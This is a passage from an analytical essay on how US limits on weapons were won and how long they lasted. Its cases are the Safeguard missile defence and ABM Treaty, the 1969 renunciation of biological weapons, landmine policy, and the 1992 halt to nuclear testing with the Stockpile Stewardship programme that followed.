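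Nixon lobbied senators himself and complained that Laird was not doing enough. On 6 August the opponents united behind an amendment by Margaret Chase Smith, a Republican, that would have stopped both research on Safeguard and its deployment, while allowing research on other systems. The senators divided 50 to 50, as Voteview's *Key Vote 91st Congress > Senate > Vote 54* records. The tie was enough to defeat the amendment, so Vice President Spiro Agnew's casting vote only changed the result to 50–51, as Time pointed out then, although popular accounts often say that his vote saved Safeguard. A milder amendment, which would have allowed research but barred deployment, lost by 51 to 49 the same day, according to Voteview. The contest was never close in the House, which in October refused by 270 votes to 93 to remove the research money, Voteview shows.

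Local economic interests do not explain the split well, since the statistical study of these votes described earlier found that ideology mattered more. The president did most of the persuading, and there is little sign that contractors saved the programme.

### The treaty

The following August the Senate rejected an amendment against additional sites by 52 votes to 47, according to Voteview, and a narrower one by 53 to 45. By then the administration had a new argument. NZPA-Reuter's *NIXON WINS* (1970) reported that it told senators it needed Safeguard as a bargaining point in arms talks with the Soviet Union. But the Senate would pay only for sites that protected missiles, and it never endorsed the nationwide defence of the population that Nixon wanted most. The opponents had therefore limited the programme, although they lost those votes.

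The American offers in the negotiations did not match what the United States was building. In April 1970 the American delegation offered to let each country defend only its capital. The Soviet Union, which already had a system around Moscow, promptly accepted, but the Senate would not fund a site at Washington. The delegation later proposed that the United States keep four sites and the Soviet Union one, which Soviet negotiators called "manifestly inequitable". In January 1971 Kissinger complained privately that the administration was "justifying a missile defense which won't work".

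Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty on 26 May 1972. It allowed each country 100 interceptors at each of two sites, one to defend its capital and one to defend a missile field. The Senate approved it by 88 votes to 2, according to the U.S. Army's *SMDC History*. A 1974 protocol cut the allowance to one site per country.

The Pentagon accepted the treaty, but Laird told Congress in June 1972 that his support depended on money for new offensive weapons, including the Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber. This counts against the premise that compensation never works, although the Pentagon already doubted the value of what it was giving up.

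The federal government also spent millions of dollars to steady the local economy in Montana after the Pentagon cancelled the half-built site there and left thousands of workers in the region without jobs, according to Malmstrom Air Force Base's *SAFEGUARD ABM Program in North Central Montana* (2025). The Army estimated the "lost effort" across the whole Safeguard programme at $481 million.

### The closure of the North Dakota site

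The remaining site, near Grand Forks, reached full operation on 28 September 1975 according to Lang (2017), in *SMDC History*, or on 1 October according to other Army records. The House voted on 2 October to close it, but the Pentagon had already been planning for two years to wind the site down. In the summer of 1973 Defense Secretary James Schlesinger had told the Army to prepare for reduced operations, and Schwartz writes that Army officials had already chosen 1 July 1976 as the closing date. On that account, Congress brought the closure forward by about five months.

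The House Appropriations Committee gave a military reason for ending Safeguard. A single site with 100 interceptors could not protect the Minuteman force against the multiple-warhead missiles the Soviet Union had begun to deploy. In November the Senate first rejected a proposal by Edward Kennedy to close the installation, then accepted another from him that kept only the radar equipment working, the University Daily Kansan (1975) reported. The House approved the final defence appropriation by 314 votes to 57, according to Voteview. President Gerald Ford signed it on 9 February 1976. The White House's *H.R. 9861* (1976) file shows that he objected to clauses on Angola and ammunition plants, but not to the end of Safeguard. The Pentagon called the bill's cuts substantial but acceptable.

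The site employed about 1,300 contractors and 620 soldiers and Army civilians, and the nearby town of Langdon depended on it. *Phase-Out / Abandonment of the SRMSC*, an extract from the Historic American Engineering Record, reports that Langdon lost 45 percent of its population after the closure. This local dependence protected the system less than it is supposed to, because it was concentrated in one corner of a state with a single House member, and because the firms had already collected most of what they would ever earn from building the system.

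### Did the opposition win?

On one reading, organised opposition beat a large programme that contractors supported. Protest pushed the sites away from cities, and the Senate kept the system small. Raymond Garthoff, who took part in the arms talks, thought the struggle in Congress had made Nixon more willing to trade Safeguard away.

This reading is weakest on the contractors. In April 1970 Bell Laboratories warned the White House that Safeguard would meet its specifications but that its contribution to military missions would be "very slight". Bell also wanted to leave missile defence once it had finished the job. Its parent, AT&T, had a telephone monopoly and did not need the work. The Army's missile-defence agency was also disparaging Safeguard, to promote its own design. By one Army estimate, the first two sites would save only 20 of the 1,000 Minuteman missiles in an all-out attack.

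The rival reading is that the government gave up a poor system in exchange for Soviet limits and moved the money to multiple-warhead missiles. Each part needs qualifying. According to the U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1975* (1978), 47 of Safeguard's 54 tests met their objectives. The problem was that Nixon assigned Safeguard to protect silos against a huge Soviet attack, using radars that engineers had designed for a small Chinese one.

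Nixon probably wanted the missile-defence system itself and decided to trade it when the Senate would not pay for all of it. He told the scientist Jerome Wiesner in 1969 that he needed a "bargaining chip with the Russians", and made the same claim in his memoirs, but Spinardi found no conclusive evidence in the archives that this was his only aim, and doubts that it was. Kissinger had advised Nixon in May 1969 that a total ban was probably against American interests. And if Nixon had wanted only a bargaining chip, he would have had little reason to push for defence of the population, the part of the system Congress liked least.

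The United States began to deploy Minuteman III, with three warheads on each missile, in 1970, two years before the treaty. In June 1975 the Senate voted 56 to 27 against cutting 50 of these missiles from the budget and, on the same day, 54 to 39 against stopping work on a successor to Safeguard, according to Voteview. Offensive missiles and defensive research therefore kept their support while Safeguard lost its own, but this does not show that Safeguard's money went to the missiles.

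The two readings are largely compatible. The opposition kept the programme small, the treaty then made it hard to enlarge, and at that size hardly anyone in the Army or at Bell Laboratories thought it worth defending. Spinardi concludes that the vested interests of the military-industrial complex are "far from all-powerful". That is right about their ability to keep a programme alive. But the case is a weaker test of whether they can defeat a limit they strongly oppose, because by 1972 neither the Army nor the lead contractor cared enough about Safeguard to resist much.

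### How long the limit lasted

The treaty restricted what each country could deploy but left room for research, which never stopped. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative, which began in 1983, explored lasers, weapons in space and interceptors that destroy a warhead by hitting it. His administration argued in 1985 that the treaty allowed more testing of such technologies than earlier governments had believed. Congress disagreed, and from 1987 it withheld money for tests that the stricter reading prohibited. By Schwartz's count, the country spent $51 billion on missile defence between Reagan's announcement and early 1997 without deploying a national system. Contractors could therefore profit from missile defence while the limit held, which probably made the limit easier for them to accept and also sustained an industry that would gain from its removal.

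Support for the treaty weakened after the Soviet Union collapsed. In 1995 the House voted for deployment at the earliest practical date and refused, by 242 votes to 185, to guarantee that this would respect the treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *House Approves Fast Deployment of Anti-Missiles*. President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice in December 2001, and the treaty ended in June 2002 without a vote in Congress, after its limit had held for thirty years. Spinardi attributes the revival of missile defence mainly to a change in the threat, because a defence that could not stop thousands of Soviet warheads looked more useful against a handful from North Korea or Iran. Contractors gained from the withdrawal, but they had been interested in missile defence all along, so their interest does not explain the timing.

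President Donald Trump's Golden Dome programme goes far beyond what the treaty would have permitted. It is a layered national defence that includes interceptors in orbit. Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman, Raytheon, Booz Allen Hamilton and Anduril are among the firms developing prototypes of these interceptors, according to Jamison (2026), in *Space Force Plans 2027 Flight Demonstrations for Golden Dome's Orbital Interceptors*. The programme's director puts the cost at $185 billion, but the Congressional Budget Office estimated that a notional system of the same kind would cost about $1.2 trillion over 20 years. More than 60 percent of that would pay for 7,800 space interceptors, which could engage only ten targets at once, according to The War Zone's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost*. The budget office also warned that such a system could not fully counter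 a large Russian or Chinese attack, which is much the same objection that scientists had raised to Safeguard.

This time the objection has not produced a comparable revolt in the Senate. Congress gave Golden Dome nearly $25 billion in 2025, and the Pentagon aims for a first working capability by the summer of 2028 and a complete system in 2035, according to DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026). For fiscal 2027 the Pentagon asked for $398 million through the ordinary budget and $17.1 billion through a separate one-time bill. Senate appropriators objected in November but wrote that they support the programme. Their own bill would instead add $9.4 billion to the ordinary budget and require an independent cost estimate.

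## Biological weapons and landmines: what the military would give up

By 1972 neither the Army nor its lead contractor cared much about Safeguard, so we can't learn much from its closure about whether a limit on weapons has to be acceptable to the military or to contractors. Biological weapons and antipersonnel landmines are more informative, because private firms made little money from either. The United States gave up biological weapons entirely, but it still keeps landmines after restricting them for more than thirty years.

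### The review of 1969

The Army had worked on biological weapons since the Second World War. Its scientists developed them at Fort Detrick in Maryland, and an arsenal at Pine Bluff, Arkansas, filled munitions with agents such as the bacteria that cause anthrax and tularemia. The government owned both sites, and no large company depended on the work.

In March 1968 thousands of sheep died near an Army proving ground in Utah after a test of nerve gas, and members of Congress began to question chemical and biological weapons together. Melvin Laird, the defence secretary who had halted Sentinel, asked for an immediate review of both programmes, according to the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*. The National Security Archive dates his request to April 1969 and adds that he expected more criticism. The review began on 28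 May and reached the National Security Council on 10 November.

Laird wanted to stop making biological weapons and keep only defensive research, such as work on vaccines. The President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of outside scientists, also recommended ending the offensive programme and destroying the stocks. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, were the main dissenters and wanted to keep some ability to wage biological war.

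President Nixon sided with Laird and the scientists. On 25 November 1969 he renounced all biological weapons, whose consequences he called "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable", and limited the programme to defensive research. He kept the chemical arsenal, which the military valued more. His statement left open whether he was also renouncing toxins, poisons that living things produce but that chemists might also make. The chiefs wanted to keep toxins, which would have preserved part of the programme under another name, but Nixon renounced them as well in February 1970.

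### Why consent was cheap

Commanders had few battlefield uses for biological weapons. A biological attack takes days to make anyone ill, so it cannot stop an advancing army. Wind and sunlight affect how far the agent spreads and how long it survives, and many agents do not store well.

It might still have worked against cities, since trials over the Pacific in the 1960s suggested that aircraft could spread an agent over a very large area. But the United States already had thousands of nuclear warheads for attacking cities. Nixon's speechwriter William Safire recalled him saying, "If somebody uses germs on us, we'll nuke 'em." The Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, who knew Kissinger and lobbied him, argued that biological weapons are much cheaper than nuclear ones, so American work on them might show poorer countries how to threaten the United States. By that reasoning, the United States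 would be safer if no country had them, including itself.

The government also found new uses for the buildings. Nixon announced in 1971 that part of Fort Detrick would become a cancer research centre, and the Pine Bluff plant became a federal toxicology laboratory. These conversions helped compensate the staff and the two towns, but they came after the decision, so they cannot explain why the Pentagon's leaders agreed.

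### The convention and the Soviet programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature on 10 April 1972. It bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons but has no inspection system. The US Senate approved it unanimously in December 1974, and it came into force the following March.

The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its own programme. From the early 1970s, tens of thousands of people worked on it for Biopreparat, which appeared to be a civilian drug and vaccine enterprise. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist, defected in 1989 and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that it had existed.

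Opponents of restraint cite this history as proof that a rival will cheat. In R Street Institute's *Stop the AI Pause*, Brent Orrell, Adam Thierer and Chris Meserole used it to argue against the six-month pause proposed in 2023, writing that the Soviet Union had ignored the treaty and "raced ahead". The Soviet Union did violate the treaty, but supporters of restraint can answer that the convention gave nobody the right to inspect Soviet laboratories, so its failure is a reason to demand verification. They can also point out that cheating gave the Soviet Union no known military advantage. That second answer depends on the American nuclear arsenal, and would offer little reassurance about a weapon that nuclear threats could not deter.

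Some of the people who cheated thought they were keeping up with the United States. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who emigrated in 1992, wrote that he had believed the Americans were secretly continuing their weapons program too. Inspections might have corrected that belief, but in 2001 the United States rejected a draft inspection system, citing risks to its defensive research and to companies' trade secrets.

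The Soviet cheating gave the American military a strong argument for reversing the limit, but the military made little use of it. The Reagan administration publicly accused the Soviet Union of violating the convention and spent more on defences, yet the Pentagon never resumed making biological weapons. A Senate committee revealed in 1975 that the Central Intelligence Agency had kept a small quantity of shellfish toxin against Nixon's order. In 1990 Congress made it a crime to produce or possess biological weapons.

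### Landmines: who made them

An antipersonnel mine explodes when somebody steps on it or comes near. Persistent mines stay dangerous for years, while non-persistent mines have a timer that should destroy them and a battery that should run down if the timer fails.

Patrick Leahy, a Democratic senator from Vermont, led the campaign in Congress against antipersonnel mines. In 1992 he attached a one-year export moratorium to the annual defence bill, and Congress kept extending it. The United States had exported 4.4 million of these mines to at least 34 countries between 1969 and 1992, according to Multinational Monitor.

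The makers had little reason to resist. In *Exposing the Source* (1997), the campaign group Human Rights Watch identified 47 American companies that had worked on these mines, their components or their delivery systems, more than twice as many as the Pentagon had acknowledged. Human Rights Watch asked the companies to renounce the work, and 17 had agreed by the time of the report, starting with Motorola. Multinational Monitor put the total at 19 the next year. In April 2000 the group went back to 27 companies that had refused, according to its *Production of Antipersonnel Mines*.

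Most of the firms made only parts. Human Rights Watch's *U.S. Antipersonnel Mine Component Suppliers* explains that the Pentagon usually hired one large company, which bought components from many others, and that workers often assembled the mines in government-owned factories. A maker of computer chips could give up this business at almost no cost and protect its reputation. Alliant Techsystems, a munitions company, had more to lose because its subsidiary Accudyne assembled a large share of the mines. *Meet the People Who Make Land Mines* reports that Alliant would not promise to stop. But American stockpiles were full, and production had ended by 1997.

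### The ban on use and the Ottawa treaty

The Pentagon fought much harder over its own use of mines. In August 1995 the Senate voted 67 to 27 for a one-year moratorium on using antipersonnel mines, with exceptions for international borders and demilitarised zones. Congress delayed the moratorium's start for three years and put it in a foreign aid law that President Bill Clinton signed in February 1996.

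Leahy's landmine moratorium never took effect. In July 1997 the Joint Chiefs and the regional commanders signed a joint letter against a stronger bill from Leahy and the Republican Chuck Hagel, which about 60 senators had co-sponsored. The letter became known as the "64-star letter" because sixteen four-star officers had signed it. The bill failed to become law. The earlier moratorium had passed in a foreign aid bill, but in October 1998, about four months before it would have begun, Congress repealed it through a clause in the armed services committees' defence bill.

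Clinton had wanted a worldwide ban on antipersonnel mines. His government introduced a United Nations resolution for one in November 1996, and the General Assembly adopted the same language a month later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Anti-Personnel Landmine Use Policy* (2024). But when countries negotiated the Ottawa treaty in 1997, the American delegation arrived late and proposed five changes. The other countries rejected them, according to the Institute for Policy Studies, and Clinton refused to sign the treaty, which bans making, using, stockpiling and transferring antipersonnel mines.

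His main reason was Korea. Seoul lies about 30 miles from the demilitarised zone, and American commanders wanted mines to slow a North Korean invasion until reinforcements arrived. The Pentagon also wanted to keep weapons that scatter antipersonnel mines among anti-tank mines, so that enemy soldiers could not easily clear a path for their vehicles.

Nearly all serving military leaders opposed a ban, but fifteen retired commanders had endorsed one in a 1996 open letter to Clinton. They included Norman Schwarzkopf, who led the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War. FCNL (2021), a Quaker lobbying group, quotes Alfred Gray, a former head of the Marine Corps, who said in 1995 that "we kill more Americans with our own mines than we do anyone else". It also cites a 2002 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found no Pentagon data showing that American mines had caused any enemy casualties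 in the Gulf War. But the Heritage Foundation (2022), a conservative think tank, cites studies by the National Research Council and NATO that found these mines crucial on the battlefield.

In May 1998 the White House promised Leahy that the United States would join the treaty by 2006 if the Pentagon found suitable alternatives. The arrangement gave the Pentagon money for research and let it judge whether the research had succeeded. President George W. Bush dropped the goal of joining in 2004.

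### Six policies in thirty years

Later presidents kept changing the rules on use, as the Congressional Research Service and the Pentagon's own memoranda show.

| Year | President | Rule for American forces |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Clinton | No persistent mines outside Korea |
| 2004 | Bush | Persistent mines only in Korea until 2010, then nowhere; non-persistent mines anywhere |
| 2014 | Obama | No antipersonnel mines of any kind outside Korea, and no new production |
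| 2020 | Trump | Non-persistent mines anywhere, if a regional commander approves |
| 2022 | Biden | No antipersonnel mines outside Korea, and no production or exports |
| 2025 | Trump | Non-persistent mines anywhere, if a regional commander approves |

President Barack Obama banned production of the mines although the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Martin Dempsey, had called them "an important tool" a few months before. The military gave up little under the production ban. Leahy, quoted by Just Security, said it made official what had been "informal fact for a decade and a half", and the Pentagon still had just over three million mines. When Trump cancelled Obama's policy in January 2020, the White House cited the Pentagon's finding that the policy's limits could put troops at "a severe disadvantage".

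President Joe Biden restored the limits in 2022 but later broke his own rule on exports. In November 2024 his government agreed to send non-persistent mines to Ukraine, which needed them against Russian infantry. The Stimson Center notes that a second shipment followed twelve days later. FCNL counts this as the end of a 32-year pause in exports.

On 2 December 2025, Hegseth announced that Trump had rescinded Biden's policy, and the Department of War (2025) put an interim policy into force the same day. The interim policy has no geographic limits, requires every mine to self-destruct within 30 days, and stops the disposal of working mines. Hegseth's memorandum repeats whole sentences from the Department of Defense's 2020 memorandum, including the description of mines as a "force multiplier". He ordered a review within 90 days and said that the interim policy would stand until he signed a new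 one. No replacement appears to have become public. In April 2026, after the deadline, Human Rights Watch was still asking him to clarify the policy in its *Letter to Secretary Hegseth on US Landmines in Iran* (2026).

That letter followed reports that American aircraft had scattered mines near populated areas of Iran in March. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found evidence only of anti-tank mines, which the Ottawa treaty does not cover. The Army is also working on new ways to lay mines. *US Army tests autonomous mass mine-laying* (Sampson, 2026) reports that in May the Army tested a driverless truck that can scatter up to 960 mines over about 32 acres.

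Armies elsewhere have also changed their minds about landmines. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that Finland, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland have left the treaty banning them, citing regional security. American contractors had no say in those decisions, so a greater threat can evidently lead countries to abandon a limit on weapons without pressure from those contractors.

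### Did military opinion decide the outcomes?

The simplest explanation for why the country gave up biological weapons but not mines is that the military cared much more about mines, while industry had little at stake in either. If that is right, the Pentagon can block a limit without help from contractors. The events of 1997 and 1998 also come close to meeting Dahl's test, since the chiefs prevailed against limits that a president and a majority of senators had backed.

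These two cases alone cannot establish this, because they also differ in other ways. Nuclear weapons could replace biological ones, while the Pentagon said it had nothing to replace mines in Korea. Nixon could renounce biological weapons on his own terms, but Clinton faced a finished treaty that allowed no exceptions. Clinton had also avoided the Vietnam draft and quarrelled with the Joint Chiefs over gay soldiers, which made it harder for him to overrule them.

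The Joint Chiefs objected both to the limit on biological weapons in 1969 and to the landmine ban in 1997, so the military judgments were not strictly opposite. The defence secretary wanted the limit in 1969, but in 1997 Secretary William Cohen supported the chiefs. The F-22 dispute followed the 1969 pattern, with a defence secretary overruling Air Force generals. A split at the top of the Pentagon may therefore matter as much as the value of the weapon, though a split is also more likely when the weapon is worth little.

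Comparing the limits on landmines with one another is better, because the weapon, the firms and the campaigners stay the same. The halt on exports took nothing from American forces and lasted 32 years. The limit on persistent mines took little from them once they had mines with timers, and Trump kept it in 2020 and 2025. But no president has given up mines in Korea, and the two bans on using them elsewhere lasted about five years and three and a half years.

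Those two bans also show that a president can restrict weapons against military advice. Obama and Biden imposed them without the consent of Congress, so Trump could cancel each one with a new directive. To resume making biological weapons, a president would have to leave a treaty and persuade Congress to repeal a criminal law. Legal form must explain some of the difference in how long the limits lasted, but the Pentagon's opposition is one reason the ban on using mines never got a firmer legal basis.

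## Congress halts nuclear tests, 1992 to 1999

In 1992 Congress stopped nuclear tests by law, against the wishes of the president, the Pentagon and the weapons laboratories. No other American case comes closer to a legislated halt on a military technology, since presidents set the rules on landmine use by themselves. The United States has not set off a nuclear explosion since 1992.

By 1992 the United States had carried out more than a thousand nuclear tests. After a 1963 treaty banned tests above ground, it held them underground, mostly in the Nevada desert. The Energy Department, not the Pentagon, ran the tests. Its three weapons laboratories were Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Livermore in California. The government owned the laboratories but hired the University of California to manage Los Alamos and Livermore, and AT&T to manage Sandia. Neither contractor needed the work to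 survive, so the laboratories themselves, with their budgets and staff, had the most to lose from a halt in testing.

### The amendment

The House often voted to restrict tests in the 1980s, but supporters never won a majority in the Senate. In 1986 the House dropped a moratorium from the defence bill after President Reagan promised in writing to negotiate towards an end to testing. Talks on a full ban had still not begun by 1992.

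The Soviet Union stopped testing in October 1991. Russia kept to the halt, and France began its own in April 1992. On 4 June the House voted 237 to 167 to add a one-year moratorium to the defence bill, according to LCV, an environmental group, and 53 senators sponsored a similar measure. James Exon, a Nebraska Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services subcommittee on nuclear forces, thought a bare moratorium would tell the Nevada staff that their site was about to close. He worked out a compromise with Mark Hatfield, an Oregon Republican, and George Mitchell, the Democratic majority leader. The Congressional Record's *Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act* (1992) gives its terms:

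- The government could hold no tests before 1 July 1993, a halt of about nine months.
- It could then hold up to five tests a year and 15 in all, mainly to check new safety features. The president had to send Congress a plan each year and wait 90 days, during which Congress could reject it. One test a year could check reliability instead, and one could be British.
- All tests would end after 30 September 1996. The final law lifted this ban if another country tested after that date.

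A partial exemption can also win consent. Allowing some tests won over Exon, who had opposed the one-year moratorium.

The sponsors attached the amendment to the energy and water spending bill, which paid for nuclear tests as well as dams and canals. That kept it out of the defence bill, where the armed services committees would have negotiated the final wording. Pete Domenici, a Republican from New Mexico, complained that senators had turned a one-year pause into a permanent policy in 72 hours.

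The Senate adopted the amendment on 3 August by 68 votes to 26, with 17 Republicans in favour. The Los Angeles Times' *9-Month Halt of Nuclear Tests Voted by Senate* links the size of the majority to the support of Sam Nunn, chairman of the Armed Services Committee, who backed the amendment despite some doubts. Mitchell said every Democrat on Nunn's committee favoured phasing out tests. The Pentagon had therefore lost many of its usual allies in Congress before the vote. The House accepted the Senate's text on 24 September by 224 votes to 151, a day after the last American test.

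### The case for more tests

The laboratories defended testing mainly on safety grounds. A Livermore paper read out in the Senate warned that most of the warheads the country planned to keep lacked modern safety features. Some had no "insensitive" explosive, which is very unlikely to go off in a crash, and some had no fire-resistant casing around the plutonium. According to Energy Department figures, seven types of warhead needed changes that would require at least 40 tests.

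Supporters of testing could point to real failures. In 1988 new calculations at Livermore suggested that an artillery shell already deployed in Europe might explode if something struck it in the wrong place. Underground tests confirmed the danger, and the government sent teams to disable the shells. During an earlier halt in testing, from 1958 to 1961, scientists changed the explosive in another warhead and trusted their calculations, but the warhead failed when they finally tested it.

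Defense Secretary Dick Cheney called the amendment "irresponsible" and told senators that testing had no reliable substitute. But a Pentagon official, Robert Barker, had testified in March that there was not enough evidence to justify changing the warheads on ballistic missiles. The administration wanted to keep testing for safety, yet had ordered no safety changes that needed the tests. Ray Kidder, a Livermore physicist, thought four tests would be enough to fit safer explosive to both warheads of the Trident submarine missile. William Crowe, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs, endorsed a pause. The evidence supported a few more tests much better than it supported the administration's policy of testing for as long as the country had nuclear weapons.

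Jobs were also an issue. Nearly 10,000 people worked on the tests in Nevada, and both of the state's senators, Democrats Harry Reid and Richard Bryan, spoke against the amendment. Only three Democrats voted against it. As with the F-22, the states that stood to lose the most jobs had too few votes to decide the outcome.

### Why Bush signed

The White House had threatened a veto, and Congress probably could not have overridden it. The House majority for the final text was just under 60 percent, short of the two-thirds needed. However, the bill also funded the Superconducting Super Collider, a giant particle accelerator under construction in Texas, a state that mattered to President George H. W. Bush's re-election. The Los Angeles Times' *House Joins Ban on Nuclear Tests; Collider Funds May Prevent Veto* cites an anonymous senior Republican who said the project had made a veto politically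 untenable.

The administration's earlier statements support this explanation. In its *Statement of Administration Policy* on the House bill, the White House objected first to the moratorium and then to a $166 million cut to Bush's request for the collider. The House had voted in June to end the project. On the day the Senate voted to halt nuclear tests, it also voted 62 to 32 to protect the collider, according to Voteview's *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 446*. A veto would have reopened the dispute over the collider a month before the election.

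Bush signed the bill on 2 October in front of guests from the collider laboratory. In his *Statement on Signing the Energy and Water Development Appropriations Act, 1993* (Bush, 1992), he praised the collider, called the testing limits "highly objectionable" and promised to seek new legislation. He lost the election, and Congress cancelled the collider a year later.

Contractors lost the F-22 dispute to a determined president, but in 1992 the Pentagon and the laboratories lost even with the president on their side. The bill that restricted testing also included a benefit for his own state, which he wanted more than continued tests. This is the clearest failure of the third premise so far, though it also owed a good deal to luck, since few bills that restrict the military include such a benefit.

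### Stockpile Stewardship

President Clinton extended the halt in July 1993, so the government used none of its 15 permitted tests. Later that year, the defence bill for fiscal 1994 set up the Stockpile Stewardship Program to maintain the arsenal without nuclear explosions. Its scientists take warheads apart to check for ageing, replace worn parts, and run experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. They combine the results with data from old tests and use supercomputers to simulate how a warhead would behave.

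On 11 August 1995 Clinton announced he would seek a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, however small. According to a brochure from the Department of Energy (2017), he said his energy secretary and the laboratory directors had assured him they could maintain the arsenal under such a ban. He also promised to fund Stewardship, keep the laboratories modern and stay ready to resume tests, and said he would consider leaving the treaty if experts could no longer vouch for an essential weapon. He signed the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in September 1996.

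The laboratories benefited financially from the arrangement. Spending on nuclear weapons work had fallen to $3.2 billion in fiscal 1995, but the Department of Energy (1999) requested about $4.5 billion for fiscal 2000. *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, a critical 1999 article in Issues in Science and Technology, puts the Cold War average for roughly comparable work at about $4 billion a year in 1999 dollars. On those figures, the department requested more for the weapons complex after testing stopped than the complex had received in an average Cold War year.

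The article calls the programme a "political payoff". It says the laboratories had helped to defeat a test ban for decades, and the government got them to accept one by promising $4.5 billion a year for ten years. Factories in South Carolina, Missouri and Tennessee soon joined the programme, which won over more members of Congress. Contractors spread work on a fighter jet across many states in a similar way, but here the spread of jobs helped to sustain a limit on nuclear testing.

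Some of the spending was hard to justify as maintenance of existing weapons alone. The Congressional Budget Office's *Preserving the Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* (1997) found that three of the four alternatives it examined would cost less than the planned $4 billion or so a year. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, argued that the programme was meant to let the laboratories design advanced new weapons without tests, according to the Arms Control Association's *Report Criticizes Stockpile Stewardship Program* (1997). The Energy Department disagreed. If the critics were right, the laboratories were compensated partly by being allowed to continue some of the work that supporters of the ban had hoped to end.

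### What the money bought

Congress halted testing in 1992 over the laboratories' objections. It did not secure the halt by offering them the stewardship programme, which it created more than a year later, and spending kept falling until 1995. By then the laboratories had no tests to run and no new warheads to design, so they needed a new purpose whether or not a treaty followed.

The money probably helped buy the directors' support for a permanent ban. They gave Clinton their assurance as his administration was committing itself to the programme, and budgets then rose. That sequence is suggestive, but the critics' evidence for a secret bargain is largely the timing and who gained. The directors may also have believed what they told Clinton. Independent scientists who advised the Energy Department had concluded that the warheads were highly reliable and would stay so with inspection and repair.

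The halt might have been easier to reverse if the laboratories had not cooperated. In 1996 Reid and Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, proposed to let tests continue after the September deadline. The Clinton administration warned in a letter, printed in the Congressional Record, that this could derail the treaty negotiations, and the Senate set the proposal aside. If the laboratories' directors had said then that they could not do without tests, senators would have found it much harder to reject the proposal.

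The case counts against the premise that compensation never works, but the laboratories accepted a substitute for testing only after Congress had halted it and they could no longer get it back. It is far from clear whether they would have taken the same offer in 1991, while they were still testing.

### The Senate rejects the treaty

The laboratories' support was also lukewarm. In October 1999, six days before the Senate voted on the treaty, the three directors told the Armed Services Committee that Stewardship was promising but had not yet proved that it could replace tests. Opponents of the treaty quoted them at length.

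Former officials did more to hurt the treaty's chances. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of both defence and energy, argued that confidence in the weapons would decline for years and that Stewardship might not begin to halt the decline until around 2010, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Decline of the Nuclear Stockpile*. He and five other former defence secretaries, including Cheney and Laird, signed a letter against the treaty. But Defense Secretary William Cohen, Joint Chiefs chairman Henry Shelton and several former chairmen supported the treaty.

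On 13 October the Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes in favor, 51 against and one "present". The treaty needed 67 votes. Only four Republicans supported it, and no Democrat opposed it.

The party split suggests that senators were moved by more than technical doubt. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, had refused for two years to take up the treaty. When Democrats demanded action, the Republican leader, Trent Lott, offered a vote within days, after Kyl had quietly gathered enough opponents to defeat the treaty. Clinton asked for a postponement, and 62 senators signed a letter supporting one, but the two sides could not agree on terms. Many Republicans had voted to remove Clinton from office eight months earlier and had little wish to give him a victory. Still, Kyl and others had opposed a test ban on its merits for years, and some senators doubted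 that anyone could detect very small tests.

The military-industrial complex bears little responsibility for the treaty's defeat, since the Pentagon's serving leaders supported ratification. The laboratory directors' weak testimony helped the opponents, but mostly by giving them expert support for a position they already held.

The vote did not bring testing back, and most members of Congress still publicly backed the moratorium. Air & Space Forces Magazine predicted that support for Stewardship would almost surely fade, but the next budget request was 6.3 percent higher, as Gioconda (2000) told a Senate subcommittee. The government could have stopped paying if the money had been for the treaty alone, but it still needed the programme because it was not testing, and by then the laboratories and factories had come to depend on the programme.

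### The order to test again

The legal ban lapsed under its own terms in May 1998, before the treaty vote, when India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons. Since then the halt has rested on little more than presidential policy, as the landmine rules did. Yet it survived changes of party in the White House in 2001, 2009, 2017 and 2021, while the landmine rules changed repeatedly. The most likely reason is that Stewardship had given the weapons laboratories a workable substitute for tests, whereas commanders still wanted mines. Testing might also help rivals more than the United States. Experts interviewed in *Experts: Full nuclear weapons tests would backfire on US* (Losey, 2025) expected other countries to follow an American test and use the chance to catch up.

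President Trump challenged the halt at the end of October 2025. He wrote on social media that he had told the Pentagon to immediately start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Deep Cuts' *Preserving the Test Moratorium* (2026) notes that Russia had just announced tests of a nuclear-powered missile and torpedo, and that it was unclear whether Trump meant explosions. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Front and Center* (2025) pointed out that he had also addressed the wrong department. Energy Secretary Chris Wright soon said the planned tests were "noncritical explosions", which check the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear blast, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Trump: China, Russia are testing* (2025).

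State Department officials took the order more literally. In February 2026 they accused China of a secret test in June 2020. One of them, Christopher Yeaw, said the United States would return to testing. Tandon (2026), in *US says will match alleged Chinese low-yield nuclear tests*, understood him to mean small explosions. Schneider (2026), in *Why President Trump Ordered the Resumption of U.S. Nuclear Testing*, defends the order and cites suspicions of Chinese testing dating back to the 1990s.

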